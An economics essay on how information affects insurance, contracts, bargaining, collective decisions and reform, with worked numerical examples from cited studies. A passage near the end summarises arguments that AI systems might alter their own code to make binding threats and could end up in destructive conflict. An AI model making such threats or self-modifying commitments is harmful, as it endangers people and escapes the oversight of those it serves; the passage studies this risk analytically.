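
### Two ways to lose insurance

In insurance, how the gains are lost depends on whether the insurer can also see what people have learned about their risk. If it can't, low-risk people may leave the pool because the premium is too high for them, which economists call adverse selection. If the insurer can see the information and is allowed to use it, it charges high-risk people more, and those with a lasting condition may pay more for the rest of their lives. Economists call the danger of moving into a more expensive group reclassification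 risk.

A genetic test can illustrate both. Suppose everyone has 100 units and an illness would cost them 75. Half the population has a 20 per cent chance of the illness and the other half has an 80 per cent chance, but nobody knows which group they belong to until they take the test. People value units at their square root, as Ruth and Omar did before the toss. Insurers offer only full cover, and their premiums equal their costs.

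| Situation | Low-risk person | High-risk person | Worth to each person before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone insures before the test | 62.5 guaranteed | 62.5 guaranteed | 62.5 |
| People insure after the test, and insurers see the results | 85 guaranteed | 40 guaranteed | 60.4 |
| People insure after the test, and insurers can't see the results | Uninsured, as good as 81 guaranteed | 40 guaranteed | 58.7 |
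| Nobody insures | Uninsured, as good as 81 guaranteed | Uninsured, as good as 36 guaranteed | 56.25 |

If insurers see the results, everyone still buys cover against the remaining risk. The loss of 2.1 units comes from reclassification risk and is an example of the Hirshleifer effect. If insurers can't see the results, a policy priced for the whole population would leave each buyer with 62.5 units. Low-risk people value going without insurance at 81 units, so they leave. The premium then has to cover the costs of high-risk people alone, and adverse selection destroys another 1.7 units. In practice, insurers might reduce this loss by keeping some low-risk people with partial cover that high-risk people would find inadequate.

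A law that forbids insurers to use genetic results has the same effect as hiding the results from them. In this example such a ban helps nobody, since high-risk people still end up with 40 units. If only one person in a hundred were high-risk, though, a shared premium would leave everyone with 84.55 units. High-risk people would gain more than 44 units, and low-risk people would stay because they would lose less than half a unit compared with a policy priced for them alone. The pool holds together until the high-risk group reaches about 9 per cent of the population, so a ban can work well for a rare mutation and badly for a test that sorts people into large groups. Compulsory insurance would preserve the pool in both cases.

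In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic information to refuse cover or set premiums. It doesn't apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance. A similar ban is harder to apply to life insurance, because someone who learns of a fatal condition can buy a much larger policy than they otherwise would. Some people said they declined a cancer test because they feared losing health insurance. This is a fear of reclassification, and a ban addresses it only for the kinds of insurance it covers.

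### What the losses are worth in health insurance

Economists can't easily use market data to measure the value of a deal made before people learn their risks, because people already know something about their health when they choose an insurance policy. In an example from Hendren (2021), *Measuring Ex Ante Welfare in Insurance Markets*, each person has $30 and will lose between $0 and $10, with every amount equally likely. If people are fairly risk-averse, everyone would pay $5.50 for full insurance before learning their loss. The average cost is $5, so everyone gains 50 cents.

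Suppose instead that people learn exactly how much they will lose before an insurer sets its price. At a premium of $5, only those with losses above $5 buy, and their losses average $7.50. If the insurer raises the premium to $7.50, the remaining buyers lose $8.75 on average. The insurer has to keep raising the premium to cover its costs until nobody buys. An economist who measured only what people would pay once they knew their losses would find no welfare loss from this collapse, because someone who knows they will lose $8 values cover at exactly $8.

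Hendren's method estimates what everyone would have paid in advance for cheaper insurance, a value missing from ordinary market data. It combines those data with an estimate of how much more an extra dollar is worth to people who end up wanting insurance than to people who don't. He applied it to Massachusetts's subsidized insurance market for low-income adults, using 2011 data on people with incomes of about $16,000 a year. Finkelstein and colleagues had already estimated how demand and costs in this market varied with price by comparing people just above and just below the income levels at which subsidies changed. They found that without subsidies the market would have collapsed completely, partly because of adverse selection and partly because free care for the uninsured made private insurance less attractive.

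When half of those eligible have insurance, the next person to join would pay $1,232 for cover that costs $1,438, so by the usual standard the market is already too large. But Hendren estimates that before people knew anything about their health, they would have valued the expansion at $291 more, or $1,523 in total, which is more than it costs.

| | Judged after people know their demand for insurance | Judged before they know |
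|---|---|---|
| Best price | $1,581 | $1,117 |
| Share insured at that price | 41% | 54% |
| Value per person of insuring everyone, compared with no insurance | −$45 | $169 |

The two columns describe the same people and the same medical costs. They lead to opposite conclusions about compulsory insurance because only the right-hand column includes protection against turning out to need a lot of care.

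The size of the difference depends on how risk-averse people are. Hendren took his main figure from earlier research on health insurance, but it implies unusually strong risk aversion for people with such low incomes. With a more moderate coefficient of relative risk aversion of 3, the value of compulsory insurance falls from $169 to $34, and it becomes negative when the coefficient is below about 1.7. The method also assumes that insured and uninsured people have similar incomes and the same aversion to risk. The income assumption is reasonable here because Hendren looked at a narrow band of incomes, but it would be harder to defend in a market that included both rich and poor people.

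Handel, Hendel and Whinston (2015), in *Equilibria in Health Exchanges*, estimated the individual costs of adverse selection and reclassification risk, which Hendren's figures don't separate. They used three years of insurance choices and medical claims from the employees of a large American firm. Software developed at Johns Hopkins predicted each person's medical costs for the coming year from their past diagnoses and spending, and the researchers estimated the employees' risk aversion from their choices of plan. They then simulated a market of about 10,000 people aged 25 to 65, in which everyone had to buy a plan covering either about 90 per cent of costs or about 60 per cent.

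When insurers had to charge everyone the same price for the same plan, healthier people chose the cheaper plan. This raised the cost of the generous plan until nobody bought it, and everyone ended up with 60 per cent cover at $4,051 a year. Handel and colleagues estimated that this adverse selection cost a typical person $619 a year, the amount that person would pay to have the generous plan at its average cost for the whole population instead.

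They then let insurers divide people into four equal groups by predicted medical costs. This reduced adverse selection, and about a third of the healthiest group bought the generous plan. But the price of the cheaper plan now ranged from $289 for the healthiest group to $9,802 for the sickest. A typical 25-year-old who didn't know how their health would develop would pay $3,082 a year until age 65 to have a single price instead. The loss from reclassification risk was therefore about five times the loss from adverse selection. With 20 groups, it rose to $8,590 a year.

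In the genetic test example, by contrast, people were better off when insurers could use the results. The outcomes differ because low-risk people in the example could leave insurance altogether, while in the simulation they could only move to the cheaper plan. A single price does much less harm when low-risk people can't leave the market.

The estimate of $3,082 assumes that a person's income stays the same throughout life. If income rises with age and people can't borrow, pricing by health has an advantage because people pay less while they are young and relatively poor. For employees who weren't managers, the loss falls to $1,821 a year. Managers' incomes rise more steeply, and they would gain $886 a year from pricing by health in four groups. Handel and colleagues still found reclassification risk to be the larger problem when they allowed people to save and borrow. But their data came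 from one large employer, and people without steady jobs may face different risks.

In principle, a private contract could remove reclassification risk without requiring insurers to charge everyone the same price. Handel and colleagues cite Cochrane (1995), a theoretical paper on one-year policies that also insure against changes in health. If a customer developed a chronic disease, the insurer would compensate them for their higher future premiums. Cochrane found that such policies could provide full insurance if neither side had private information and both could commit to the payments. Commitment is difficult because customers who stay healthy have a reason to switch to an insurer that charges them only for their own low risk.

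### Workers who know how productive they are

A fixed wage is also a kind of insurance, since it pays the same for a slow hour as for a fast one. Workers who expect to be slow have more reason to choose it, so employers may lower the wage they offer and drive away faster workers who also want a steady income. *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (Herbst, 2026) tested this in an online market for data-entry work.

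He offered workers a choice between a standard payment per piece and an hourly wage, which he varied at random. After they had chosen but before they started work, he raised the pay of some who had accepted an hourly wage to the highest hourly rate offered. He could then compare people who earned the same wage but had accepted different offers, so any difference in their output had to come from who had accepted each offer. The random offers also let him measure separately how much hourly pay itself reduced effort, a problem economists call moral hazard.

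Herbst found that hourly pay reduced the value of a worker's output by about 8.7 per cent of the average. He also found that raising the hourly offer by 10 per cent attracted additional workers who were more productive by about 1.9 per cent of the average. The pattern remained after he accounted for workers' demographics and experience, so employers couldn't have solved the problem by screening for those characteristics.

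Herbst estimates that 55 per cent of the workers would have hourly contracts if employers knew the lowest wage each would accept, but only 49 per cent would in a competitive market where employers don't know this. The 6 per cent who lose out are willing to give up some expected pay for a steady wage, but no employer can profitably offer them one. These contracts are hard to study in ordinary data because nobody signs them. Herbst could observe them because his experiment included offers that a profit-seeking firm might not make.

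The estimated loss is small, about 5 cents per hour of work. Private knowledge shrinks this market but doesn't destroy it. For the reason Hendren gives, the figure probably leaves out part of the value of an early deal. It depends on what workers would accept once they have some idea of how productive they are, so it doesn't count what they would have paid earlier to insure against turning out to be slow. Herbst cautions that his estimates may not apply to other kinds of work. When he adapted his model to ride-hailing drivers, using another team's experiment, the estimated loss was about 6 cents an hour.

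### When public news helps against private secrets

Making more information public could reduce the damage from secrets, but it can also destroy insurance, which may do more harm than the secrets. Denderski and Stoltenberg (2015) modelled this trade-off in *On Positive Value of Information in Risk Sharing* for countries that insure each other against bad years.

In the model, countries with high incomes this year make payments to countries with low incomes. No court can enforce the arrangement, so any country may leave, but it must then live on its own income permanently. Each year every country receives a public signal and a private signal about its income next year. A rich country that expects to be rich again is the most tempted to leave. The payments can depend on the public signal but not on the private one. To keep all the rich countries in, their payments must therefore be small enough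 that even those with good private news are willing to stay.

If there are no useful private signals, more accurate public signals make the countries worse off. Suppose that high and low incomes are equally likely and that the public signal is right 70 per cent of the time. A good signal raises a country's chance of a high income next year from 50 to 70 per cent, and a bad signal lowers it to 30. Rich countries with good public news must then be allowed to pay less so that they stay in the arrangement, while those with bad news will stay even if they pay somewhat more. The reductions outweigh the extra payments because countries with good news keep more of their income, so they value each additional unit less and need more units to persuade them to stay.

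The result can reverse when private signals are accurate. Suppose that a country's private signal is right 90 per cent of the time and points to a high income. Without a useful public signal, the country sees a 90 per cent chance of a high income. A good public signal, again right 70 per cent of the time, raises that chance only to about 95 per cent, while a bad one lowers it to about 79 per cent. The bad news therefore reduces the temptation to leave by more than the good news increases it. The arrangement can then transfer more overall from rich countries to poor ones.

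Denderski and Stoltenberg prove that, in the simple version of their model, better public information always helps if private signals are accurate enough and countries can share some but not all of their risk. In their numerical illustration, the benefit and the harm roughly cancel out when private signals are right 70 per cent of the time. They also fitted a more detailed version to data on incomes and consumption across countries. In that version, better public information about developing countries produced gains equivalent to a permanent increase in consumption of up to 0.83 per cent for those countries and up to 0.26 per cent for industrial ones. These gains depend on private information being the reason developing countries share so little risk. If the main reason is something else, such as the cost of access to financial markets, publishing better data could leave them with less insurance.

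## Why parties keep learning, or rush to commit

If two parties will both lose by learning who is stronger, they should sign a deal at once or agree not to find out. But often one of them has a reason to do neither. For instance, the stronger of Forethought's two great powers could gain from delay even though the surplus was expected to shrink. In *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Ginzburg (2024) finds a similar conflict between two sides with equal power to block a project.

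### A railway that will help only one region

In Ginzburg's example, a legislature is deciding whether to build a railway through two regions, A and B. If it builds the line, a large firm will open a factory in one region, and only that region will benefit. Both regions must vote in favour and share the cost. The firm will announce its choice at an unknown date, and until then the legislature can approve the railway or wait.

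Suppose that the factory is worth 1 to the region that gets it and that the railway costs each region *c*. If both believe that A will get the factory with probability *p*, the railway is worth p − c to A and 1 − p − c to B. Neither votes for a project it expects to lose from, so they can approve the railway only while

c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c.

At a cost of 0.35, this approval window runs from 0.35 to 0.65. An announcement moves *p* to 0 or 1, and the losing region then blocks the railway permanently. If the cost is above 0.5, there is no window.

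The regions are risk-neutral, so, unlike Ruth and Omar, they don't need insurance. They lose the railway because they have no way to share its benefit. If the firm chose A, A would gain 0.65 from the railway and B would lose 0.35, so both would be better off if A paid B 0.5 for its vote. Ginzburg's model has no such payments, and the problem is less serious when real parties can make them.

The regions also learn from the firm's silence. Ginzburg assumes that the announcement tends to come sooner if it favours A. Let *a* be the yearly rate at which news arrives if A will get the factory, *b* the lower rate if B will, and p₀ the probability at the start. After *t* years of silence, the probability that A will get the factory is

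pₜ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) × e^((a − b)t)).

The value of *p* falls over time, because each month without news makes it more likely that the factory is coming to B. A therefore gains nothing by waiting and votes for the railway as long as *p* is at least *c*, so B in effect decides when the railway gets approved. B has a reason to delay, since its prospects improve with time. But if B waits too long, the firm may announce its choice, or *p* may fall so low that A withdraws its support.

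Suppose that *p* starts at 0.6, that the news rates are 0.4 and 0.1 a year, and that the regions hardly mind waiting for their benefits. At a cost of 0.35, B holds out until *p* has fallen to 0.35, the last moment at which A will still agree. That takes

t = ln(1.5 × 0.65/0.35) / 0.3 ≈ 3.4 years,

and the chance that the firm is still silent by then is 0.6e^(−0.4t) + 0.4e^(−0.1t), or about 44 per cent.

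| | Approve at once | B chooses the date | One-year deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval | 100% | 44% | 76% |
| Expected gain for A | 0.250 | 0 | 0.135 |
| Expected gain for B | 0.050 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Total | 0.300 | 0.131 | 0.229 |

The regions keep learning because B gains 0.081 from the delay, even though A loses 0.250. Ending the wait requires both regions to vote yes, so either can prolong it.

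A deadline after which the legislature can no longer approve the railway forces B to decide sooner. Ginzburg proves that some deadline raises the two sides' total welfare whenever they would otherwise wait, unless the project is costly and A has very few members. With a cost of 0.35, this exception applies only if A has less than 9 per cent of the membership. A compulsory waiting period never helps.

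### Why a costlier project can pass more often

A higher cost can make approval more likely. With the same news rates and starting probability, the results are:

| Cost to each region | Wait before approval | Chance of approval | Total expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | None | 100% | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 years | 56% | 0.28 |
| 0.35 | 3.4 years | 44% | 0.13 |
| 0.40 | 2.7 years | 51% | 0.10 |
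| 0.45 | 2.0 years | 59% | 0.06 |

The turning point is a cost of √b/(√a + √b), which is one third here. Below it, B approves the railway while A would still wait longer. In this range, a higher cost makes B more cautious about paying for A's factory, so B waits longer and approval becomes less likely. Above one third, B waits until A is about to withdraw. A would withdraw sooner from a costlier railway, so B has to agree sooner and the firm has less time to make its announcement.

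The railway is still worse overall at 0.40 than at 0.35, because B's expected gain falls while A's stays at zero. Ginzburg suggests this effect could help explain why legislatures approve wasteful transport projects, but the paper is purely theoretical and such projects have many other possible causes.

A project can also do better if it looks less promising for A. At a cost of 0.25, lowering the starting probability from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the chance of approval from 56 to 79 per cent. A's expected gain rises from about 0.10 to 0.14 and B's from 0.18 to 0.26. If A could choose the route, it might therefore propose one that was less convenient for itself. (Ginzburg's formal statement of this result has the effect on payoffs the wrong way round, but his proof and discussion support it.)

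All of this depends on the absence of news always moving *p* in the same direction. If both kinds of news arrived at the same rate, *p* would stay the same until news came, and the regions would either approve the railway immediately or never approve it. Ginzburg notes that his argument generally fails if the absence of news could move *p* in either direction. It therefore applies better to waiting for one decisive announcement than to a long rivalry in which the lead shifts between the sides.

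### Voting not to look

Some groups do manage to stop learning. In *When collective ignorance is bliss*, Ginzburg and Guerra (2019) studied committees that could vote to learn a reform's consequences at no cost before deciding on it. They found that groups with conflicting preferences tend to seek less information, in theory and in a laboratory experiment.

Figueroa, Guerra and Silva (2026), in *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions*, explain why information can be worth more or less to a member of a group than to someone deciding alone. In their example, Jane and two others will decide by majority vote whether to adopt a change, and Jane is equally likely to lose 1 or gain 6 from it. If she were deciding alone, she would adopt it, and learning the outcome beforehand would be worth 0.5 to her because she could avoid the loss. In the group, the same information is worth 3 to her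 if the others would reject the change without it but one of them would side with her once the outcome was known. It is worth nothing to her if the others' preferences mean that the change will pass whatever they learn.

Figueroa and colleagues prove that people become more willing to vote for information when the group would disagree without it, and less willing when the group would disagree after receiving it. They tested this on students at a Colombian university, each voting alongside two computer players. The students behaved as predicted when the information would have changed their own preferred choice, but the results were inconclusive when it wouldn't have.

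By this reasoning, Ruth and Omar should both vote against looking at the coin, because they agree before the toss that pooling is best but would disagree afterwards. The two regions find it harder to stop learning because they already disagree about when to approve the railway, and B can continue the learning alone.

### Looking before you sign

A party may also investigate privately so that it can refuse a bad contract. Crémer and Khalil (1992), in *Gathering Information before Signing a Contract*, study someone who has received an offer and can pay to learn the relevant facts before accepting it. They show that the party making the offer chooses terms that remove the incentive to investigate.

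Suppose a builder is offered a fixed-price contract for work that will cost him either 20 or 60, with equal odds. He will learn which once work begins, or he can pay 5 to find out before signing. At a price of 40, he breaks even on average if he signs without checking. If he checks and signs only when his costs are low, he makes an average of ½ × (40 − 20) − 5 = 5. So he checks, and half the time there is no contract. At a price of 50, he makes 10 on average whether or not he checks, so he is willing to sign without checking. The customer has to pay 10 more than the average cost to keep him from paying for information he would soon get for free.

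The customer can prevent this waste because the offer comes before the investigation. *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design* (Pavan and Tirole, 2023) describes a later model by Crémer, Khalil and Rochet in which the builder can investigate before he sees an offer, and the customer can't always stop him.

Dang (2008), in *Bargaining with endogenous information*, shows that the possibility of gathering information can block a deal, even if neither side gathers any and both know they would gain from trading. An earlier working paper, *Alternating Offer Bargaining with Endogenous Information* (2006), gives the conditions. Suppose an asset has a basic value of 100 or 200, with equal odds. It is worth 5 more than its basic value to the buyer and 5 less to the seller, so a trade always creates a surplus of 10. The buyer makes a single offer, and the seller can pay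 to learn the basic value before answering.

| Seller's cost of looking | Result | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | No trade | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | Sale at 155 | 10 | 0 |
| 22 | Sale at 151 | 6 | 4 |
| 25 or more | Sale at 145 | 0 | 10 |

When looking costs 15, the seller would look even at a price of 155, which would give him the whole surplus. He would make 10 by accepting without looking, but ½ × (155 − 95) − 15 = 15 by looking and selling only if the basic value was 100. The buyer would then be paying 155 for an asset worth 105 to her, so she makes no offer that the seller would accept. In the next two rows she has to share the surplus to keep him from looking. At a cost of 20 she has to give him all of it, which leaves her indifferent between trading and not trading.

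So the option to investigate can strengthen a party's bargaining position even if the party never investigates. Myerson and Satterthwaite's bargainers failed to trade because each already had a secret, but here the possibility that one of them will acquire a secret is enough to prevent trade. The seller's threat depends on having time to investigate between the offer and the answer. Dang argues that without that time the seller wouldn't investigate at all, because the buyer could then make an offer that left the seller unable to recover the cost of investigating.

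Pavan and Tirole study a case where information is useful but one party has too strong a reason to gather it. Suppose a product will be worth 100 to a buyer if the standard design suits her and 40 if it doesn't. The seller can correct a wrong design after signing at a cost of 10, and the two have equal bargaining power. The correction creates a net gain of 50, which they split equally, so the buyer pays 35 and the seller makes a profit of 25. A wrong design therefore costs the buyer 35, although the joint loss is only 10. Pavan and Tirole call the gap between the buyer's loss and her normal share of the joint loss, here 35 − 5 = 30, her "relative exposure to the unexpected".

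If the seller thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the standard design is right, discovering a flaw before signing saves the buyer 29 units but saves the pair only 10. The buyer therefore spends more on investigation than is best for the pair.

The seller's expectations can increase this pressure. If he expects the buyer to investigate thoroughly, he takes her silence as a sign that the design is fine and charges a higher price. If she hadn't investigated, she would pay that price without knowing whether the design suited her, so his expectation gives her more reason to investigate. The game can then have several equilibria with different amounts of investigation, and she is better off in the one with the least. But she can't reach it just by cutting back, because the seller doesn't see how much she investigates.

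### Ignorance as a weapon

A bargainer can sometimes gain by staying ignorant while the other side is informed. Thomas Schelling suggested in 1956 that ignorance might be a strength in bargaining, and *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2013) confirmed this in an experiment. A proposer chose between two offers, one of which always paid the proposer more. Chance determined whether that offer was also better for the responder, who always knew whether it was and could reject the proposer's choice. Ignorance plausibly helped because people are less likely to punish a selfish offer if the proposer couldn't have known that it would hurt them.

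Ignorance can also protect a party from threats. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that care only about the consequences of their choices and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent will give in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse for it, and will make a threat if it expects the other side to give in. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. If both do so before seeing what the other has done, they crash.

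Suppose Ruth and Omar have 100 units to divide and get nothing if they disagree. Each can either commit now to demanding 70 or wait to see what the other does. If both wait, they split the units evenly. If only one commits, the other accepts 30, and if both commit, neither gets anything. Ruth does better by committing whenever she thinks the chance that Omar has committed is below 40 per cent. In one equilibrium, each commits with a probability of 40 per cent. Both then commit and get nothing 16 per cent of the time, and each gets 42 units on average, although each would get 50 if both waited.

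Kokotajlo worries that advanced AI systems could make such commitments by altering their own code, before they have thought carefully about them. In his example, two AI systems each decide to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One thinks it is bullying to ask for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

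These standards can be close and still conflict. Suppose the two systems are dividing 100 units, and the first values units in proportion to their number while the second values them by their square root. The Nash solution gives the first system 66.7 units, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 61.8. If the first insists on its Nash share and the second insists on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share of 38.2, their demands add up to about 105. They could end up at war over those 5 extra units, even though each only wanted to resist bullies.

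One objection is that capable systems would foresee such a disaster. Kokotajlo replies that they would want to think longer, but would also fear that others might commit in the meantime. They benefit as a group from learning more before they commit, but each benefits from committing earlier. Another objection is that brutal threats are rare among people. He answers that AI systems may find it easier to make binding threats and may have less reason to protect their reputations. He presents the argument tentatively and isn't certain that the problem is a big one. The argument is weaker where agents meet repeatedly and a reputation for giving in would invite more threats.

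When rivals make an early deal, they don't yet know which of them will be stronger. This encourages them to share, because either might turn out to be the weaker one. In a commitment race, however, the parties don't know each other's commitments, which encourages threats, because a party that hasn't yet seen a rival's demand has no reason to give in to it. Rivals who want an early deal would therefore do best to learn what the other has promised or threatened, and sign before they learn which of them will be stronger.

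### Committing to part of a plan

A party may not have to choose between committing fully and waiting. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, published *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026), which describes two AI agents, Alice and Bob, that prepare before they bargain. Each eventually chooses a program, a rule that sets its demands and what it will do if the two agents disagree. The program can respond to information about the other agent's program, so neither agent has to fix a demand in advance.

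Before choosing a program, Alice can rule out some behaviour and leave the rest open. She might commit never to accept less than half, or hand later decisions to a successor trained to treat both sides impartially. She could also become an updateless agent, which Kokotajlo likens to making many commitments at once. If Ruth and Omar had each committed only to refusing less than half, neither could have gained by demanding 70, and they could still have agreed on 50 each.

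That works only if they agree on what half means. The two systems with different definitions of bullying would need another rule for conflicting demands, such as splitting the overlap. The first would then get about 64.2 units and the second 35.8, which is better for both than a war. But if either knew about this rule before stating its demand, it could gain by asking for more, so a renegotiation rule must not reward inflated demands.

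Alice can also close the channels through which she would learn about Bob's commitments. Suppose she wants to adopt a fair but complicated program and can't yet prove she will follow it. In the meantime, Bob might commit to a high demand, but only if he expects her to find out and give way. If he knows she can't find out, he has less reason to do this.

DiGiovanni warns that this is risky, because Bob may close his channels too. Each could then commit without seeing what the other had done, like the two drivers who throw away their steering wheels. The model doesn't predict how often this would happen. It assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that the agents have no private information. It also leaves out reputation, which might make both agents more careful.

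## When ignorance blocks deals and knowledge helps them

Ruth and Omar agreed to share because neither knew who would win. The same kind of uncertainty can lead people to reject a change that most of them would gain from. Suppose that 100 people are voting on whether to open their country to foreign trade. Forty of them work in export industries and know that they will each gain 1. The other 60 work in protected industries. Twenty of these will find better jobs and gain 1, while 40 will lose 1, but none of the 60 knows which group they will be in. Each of them therefore expects

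⅓ × 1 − ⅔ × 1 = −⅓.

All 60 vote against the reform, so it fails 60 to 40 and the country gives up a total gain of 20. If the 60 had known their own futures, the 20 hidden winners among them would have voted for the reform, and it would have passed 60 to 40.

### Why the mistake lasts

The example is a version of an argument in *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991). The argument doesn't rely on voters being risk-averse or irrational. It holds even if everyone knows that a majority would support the reform once it was in place.

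Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform they later regret. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, scaled here to 100 voters, 10 people know that they will gain 30. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 30 and 70 will lose 6.7, but none of them knows which. Each of the 90 expects to gain about 1.5, so everyone votes in favour. Once people know how they have fared, 70 want to repeal the reform.

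A country that mistakenly adopts a reform finds out who gains and can reverse its decision, but a country that mistakenly rejects one learns nothing, so it has no reason to vote differently next time. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty favours the status quo. Voters who expect a repeal may also reject a reform they would have accepted if it were permanent, because retraining for a new industry doesn't pay if the old prices will soon return.

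Fernandez and Rodrik point to trade reforms in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments imposed these reforms against the wishes of business, which later became the reforms' strongest defender. This fits the argument, but business opinion may have changed partly because the firms that lost out closed, leaving the winners to speak for business.

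A promise of compensation could get the reform passed. If each of the 60 eventual winners paid 0.7 into a fund for the 40 losers, every winner would keep 0.3 and every loser would end up 0.05 ahead. All 100 people would then vote for the reform. But after it passed, the 60 winners would have the votes to cancel the payments. Fernandez and Rodrik raise this problem, which means voters need a way to make the payments binding as much as they need information.

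### The trouble with half a veil

If none of the 100 voters knew anything about their own future, each would have a 60 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 1. Each would expect to gain 0.2, and the reform would pass unanimously. It fails in the original example because the 40 export workers already know they will win. Their gains are no longer part of the gamble, which leaves the other voters with worse odds.

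The economist Ciccone (2001), in a reply also titled *Resistance to Reform*, shows that when all voters face the same odds, each person's expected gain equals the average gain. Risk-neutral voters therefore approve a policy if it raises total income and reject it if it lowers total income. In his two-period example, uncertainty blocks only policies that would have made the country poorer.

Ciccone also argues that uncertainty can help a good reform survive. Suppose some workers would have voted against free trade if they had known how much it would cost them to change industry. Once the reform passes, wages rise in the export industry, and some of these workers move there anyway. They then have a reason to vote against repeal. The reform can therefore pass and last under uncertainty even when informed voters would have rejected it. Ciccone shows that this can happen in Fernandez and Rodrik's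 own model of trade, so that model doesn't establish a general bias against reform.

### Voting on reform in the laboratory

Laboratory tests of the argument have given mixed results. In *Uncertainty and Resistance to Reform in Laboratory Participation Games*, Cason and Mui (2005) had people decide whether to pay to take part in a vote. They found that uncertainty about who would gain made reform less common even when participation was costly. Raising the cost reduced participation among both the majority and the minority.

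Paetzel, Sausgruber and Traub's *Social Preferences and Voting on Reform* (2014) came closer to Fernandez and Rodrik's example. They divided 320 people at the University of Bremen into groups of five. Each person started with 240 points, worth 9.60 euros, and each group voted twice on a reform that would raise its total by 20 per cent. Only the result of the second vote counted for payment.

In one version, two people knew that the reform would raise them to 366 points. Of the other three, one would also rise to 366 and two would fall to 171. When these three didn't know which of them would rise, each expected to lose 4 points, so purely self-interested voters should have rejected the reform. In another version, the majority would lose from the reform, but the uncertain voters expected to gain about 4 points.

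| Who gains from the reform | What voters know | Groups passing it in the first vote | Prediction for selfish voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | Who will gain | 12 of 16 | 16 |
| Three of five | Only the odds, with an expected loss | 10 of 16 | 0 |
| Two of five | Who will gain | 4 of 16 | 0 |
| Two of five | Only the odds, with an expected gain | 8 of 16 | Any number |

The gap between 12 and 10 is too small to show that uncertainty blocked the popular reform. The results support the prediction about repeal much better. Seven of the eight groups that adopted the unpopular reform under uncertainty reversed it once people knew who had lost.

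Paetzel and colleagues had also measured how each person weighed their own earnings against equality and the group's total earnings. Some people voted for reforms that would cost them money because they valued the larger total, while others voted against reforms that would benefit them because they disliked inequality.

The experiment is a weak test of whether uncertainty blocks good reforms. An expected loss of 4 points is less than 2 per cent of what each person started with, so even slight concern for the group could outweigh it. In the example with 100 voters, the expected loss is a third of what each person could gain. With only 16 groups in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. It does show that a small expected loss needn't stop people from supporting a reform that helps the group.

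### When knowledge helps people prepare

Early news can be valuable because it gives people time to prepare. Suppose Ruth and Omar could each increase their units by 10 per cent if they heard the result of the toss early enough to plan how to use those units. If they hear it before making a deal, each has an even chance of ending up with 110 or 27.5 units. Under the square-root rule, that gamble is worth about 61.9 guaranteed units, slightly less than the 62.5 they would each get by pooling without the news. The news is worth having if preparation adds more than about 11 per cent. Under the logarithmic rule, which implies more risk aversion, preparation must add more than 25 per cent.

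They would do best to sign the contract before looking at the information, which would give each of them 68.75 units. Gaballo and Ordoñez (2021), in *The Two Faces of Information*, study an economy where people can't write contracts of this kind and have to choose between insurance and preparation. One of their examples is information about where a disease is common. People in unhealthy places can then protect themselves, but they can no longer sell their houses at the price they would have got before.

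In the model, each person owns some capital, such as a plot of land, whose productivity is uncertain. Without information, owners can sell part of their land at a price based on average quality and buy small pieces of everyone else's. The good and bad plots average out, which protects them from risk. This market insurance lowers output, because people are less productive on land that isn't their own.

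If everyone learns the quality of every plot, each plot's price reflects its quality, so selling a bad plot no longer protects its owner. Nobody wants to bear the cost of working someone else's land, so trade stops. But owners can now adjust how much they work to suit their land, which Gaballo and Ordoñez call self-insurance.

They find that public information makes people worse off if their relative risk aversion is above 1, the value for logarithmic utility, and

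α/γ < Λ(1 − α)/φ.

Here α is the share of labour in production, γ measures how quickly work becomes more unpleasant as people do more of it, φ is the cost of using other people's capital, and Λ is a number between ¾ and 1 that rises with risk aversion. The left side measures how useful it is to adjust one's work, and the right side how useful it is to sell risky capital.

Suppose labour's share is two-thirds, γ is 2 and relative risk aversion is 3. The left side is then 0.33. If φ is 0.5, the right side is about 0.54, so people are better off without the information. If φ is 1, the right side falls to about 0.26 and they are better off with it. So the same people, facing the same risks, can want opposite disclosure policies depending on how easily they can trade.

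The condition on risk aversion matters too. People who value consumption by its square root have a relative risk aversion of 0.5, so in this model they always prefer to know. This is partly because Gaballo and Ordoñez describe production in a way that makes variation in the quality of capital raise average output. They say this choice favours information and that their main results hold for other descriptions of production.

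Even when everyone stays ignorant, people sell too little land. Selling land gives others more plots over which to spread their risk, but sellers ignore this benefit when deciding how much to sell. A subsidy for selling could correct this, as could a mutual fund that gave people shares in proportion to the capital they put in.

### When knowledge shortens a fight

Ignorance can also prolong a conflict in which neither side is trying to agree on a division. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models two sides in a dangerous confrontation, such as a military crisis. The risk of disaster accumulates as the confrontation escalates. Either side can end the confrontation by conceding. The side that concedes gets 1, and the other gets 1 plus the value it places on winning. If disaster comes first, both get 0.

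Each side can only estimate what winning would be worth to it. Sorokin and Winter ask what happens if both estimates become more accurate without becoming higher on average. Each estimate remains private and reveals nothing about the other.

They prove that better estimates make peace more likely, where peace means that someone concedes before disaster. If both sides know only the average benefit, μ, the probability of peace is 2/(2 + μ). The table compares this probability with the probability when each side knows its own benefit exactly and every benefit in the range is equally likely.

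| Possible benefits from winning | Chance of peace if each side knows only the average | Chance of peace if each side knows its own benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 80.0% | 87.3% |
| 0 to 2 | 66.7% | 79.2% |
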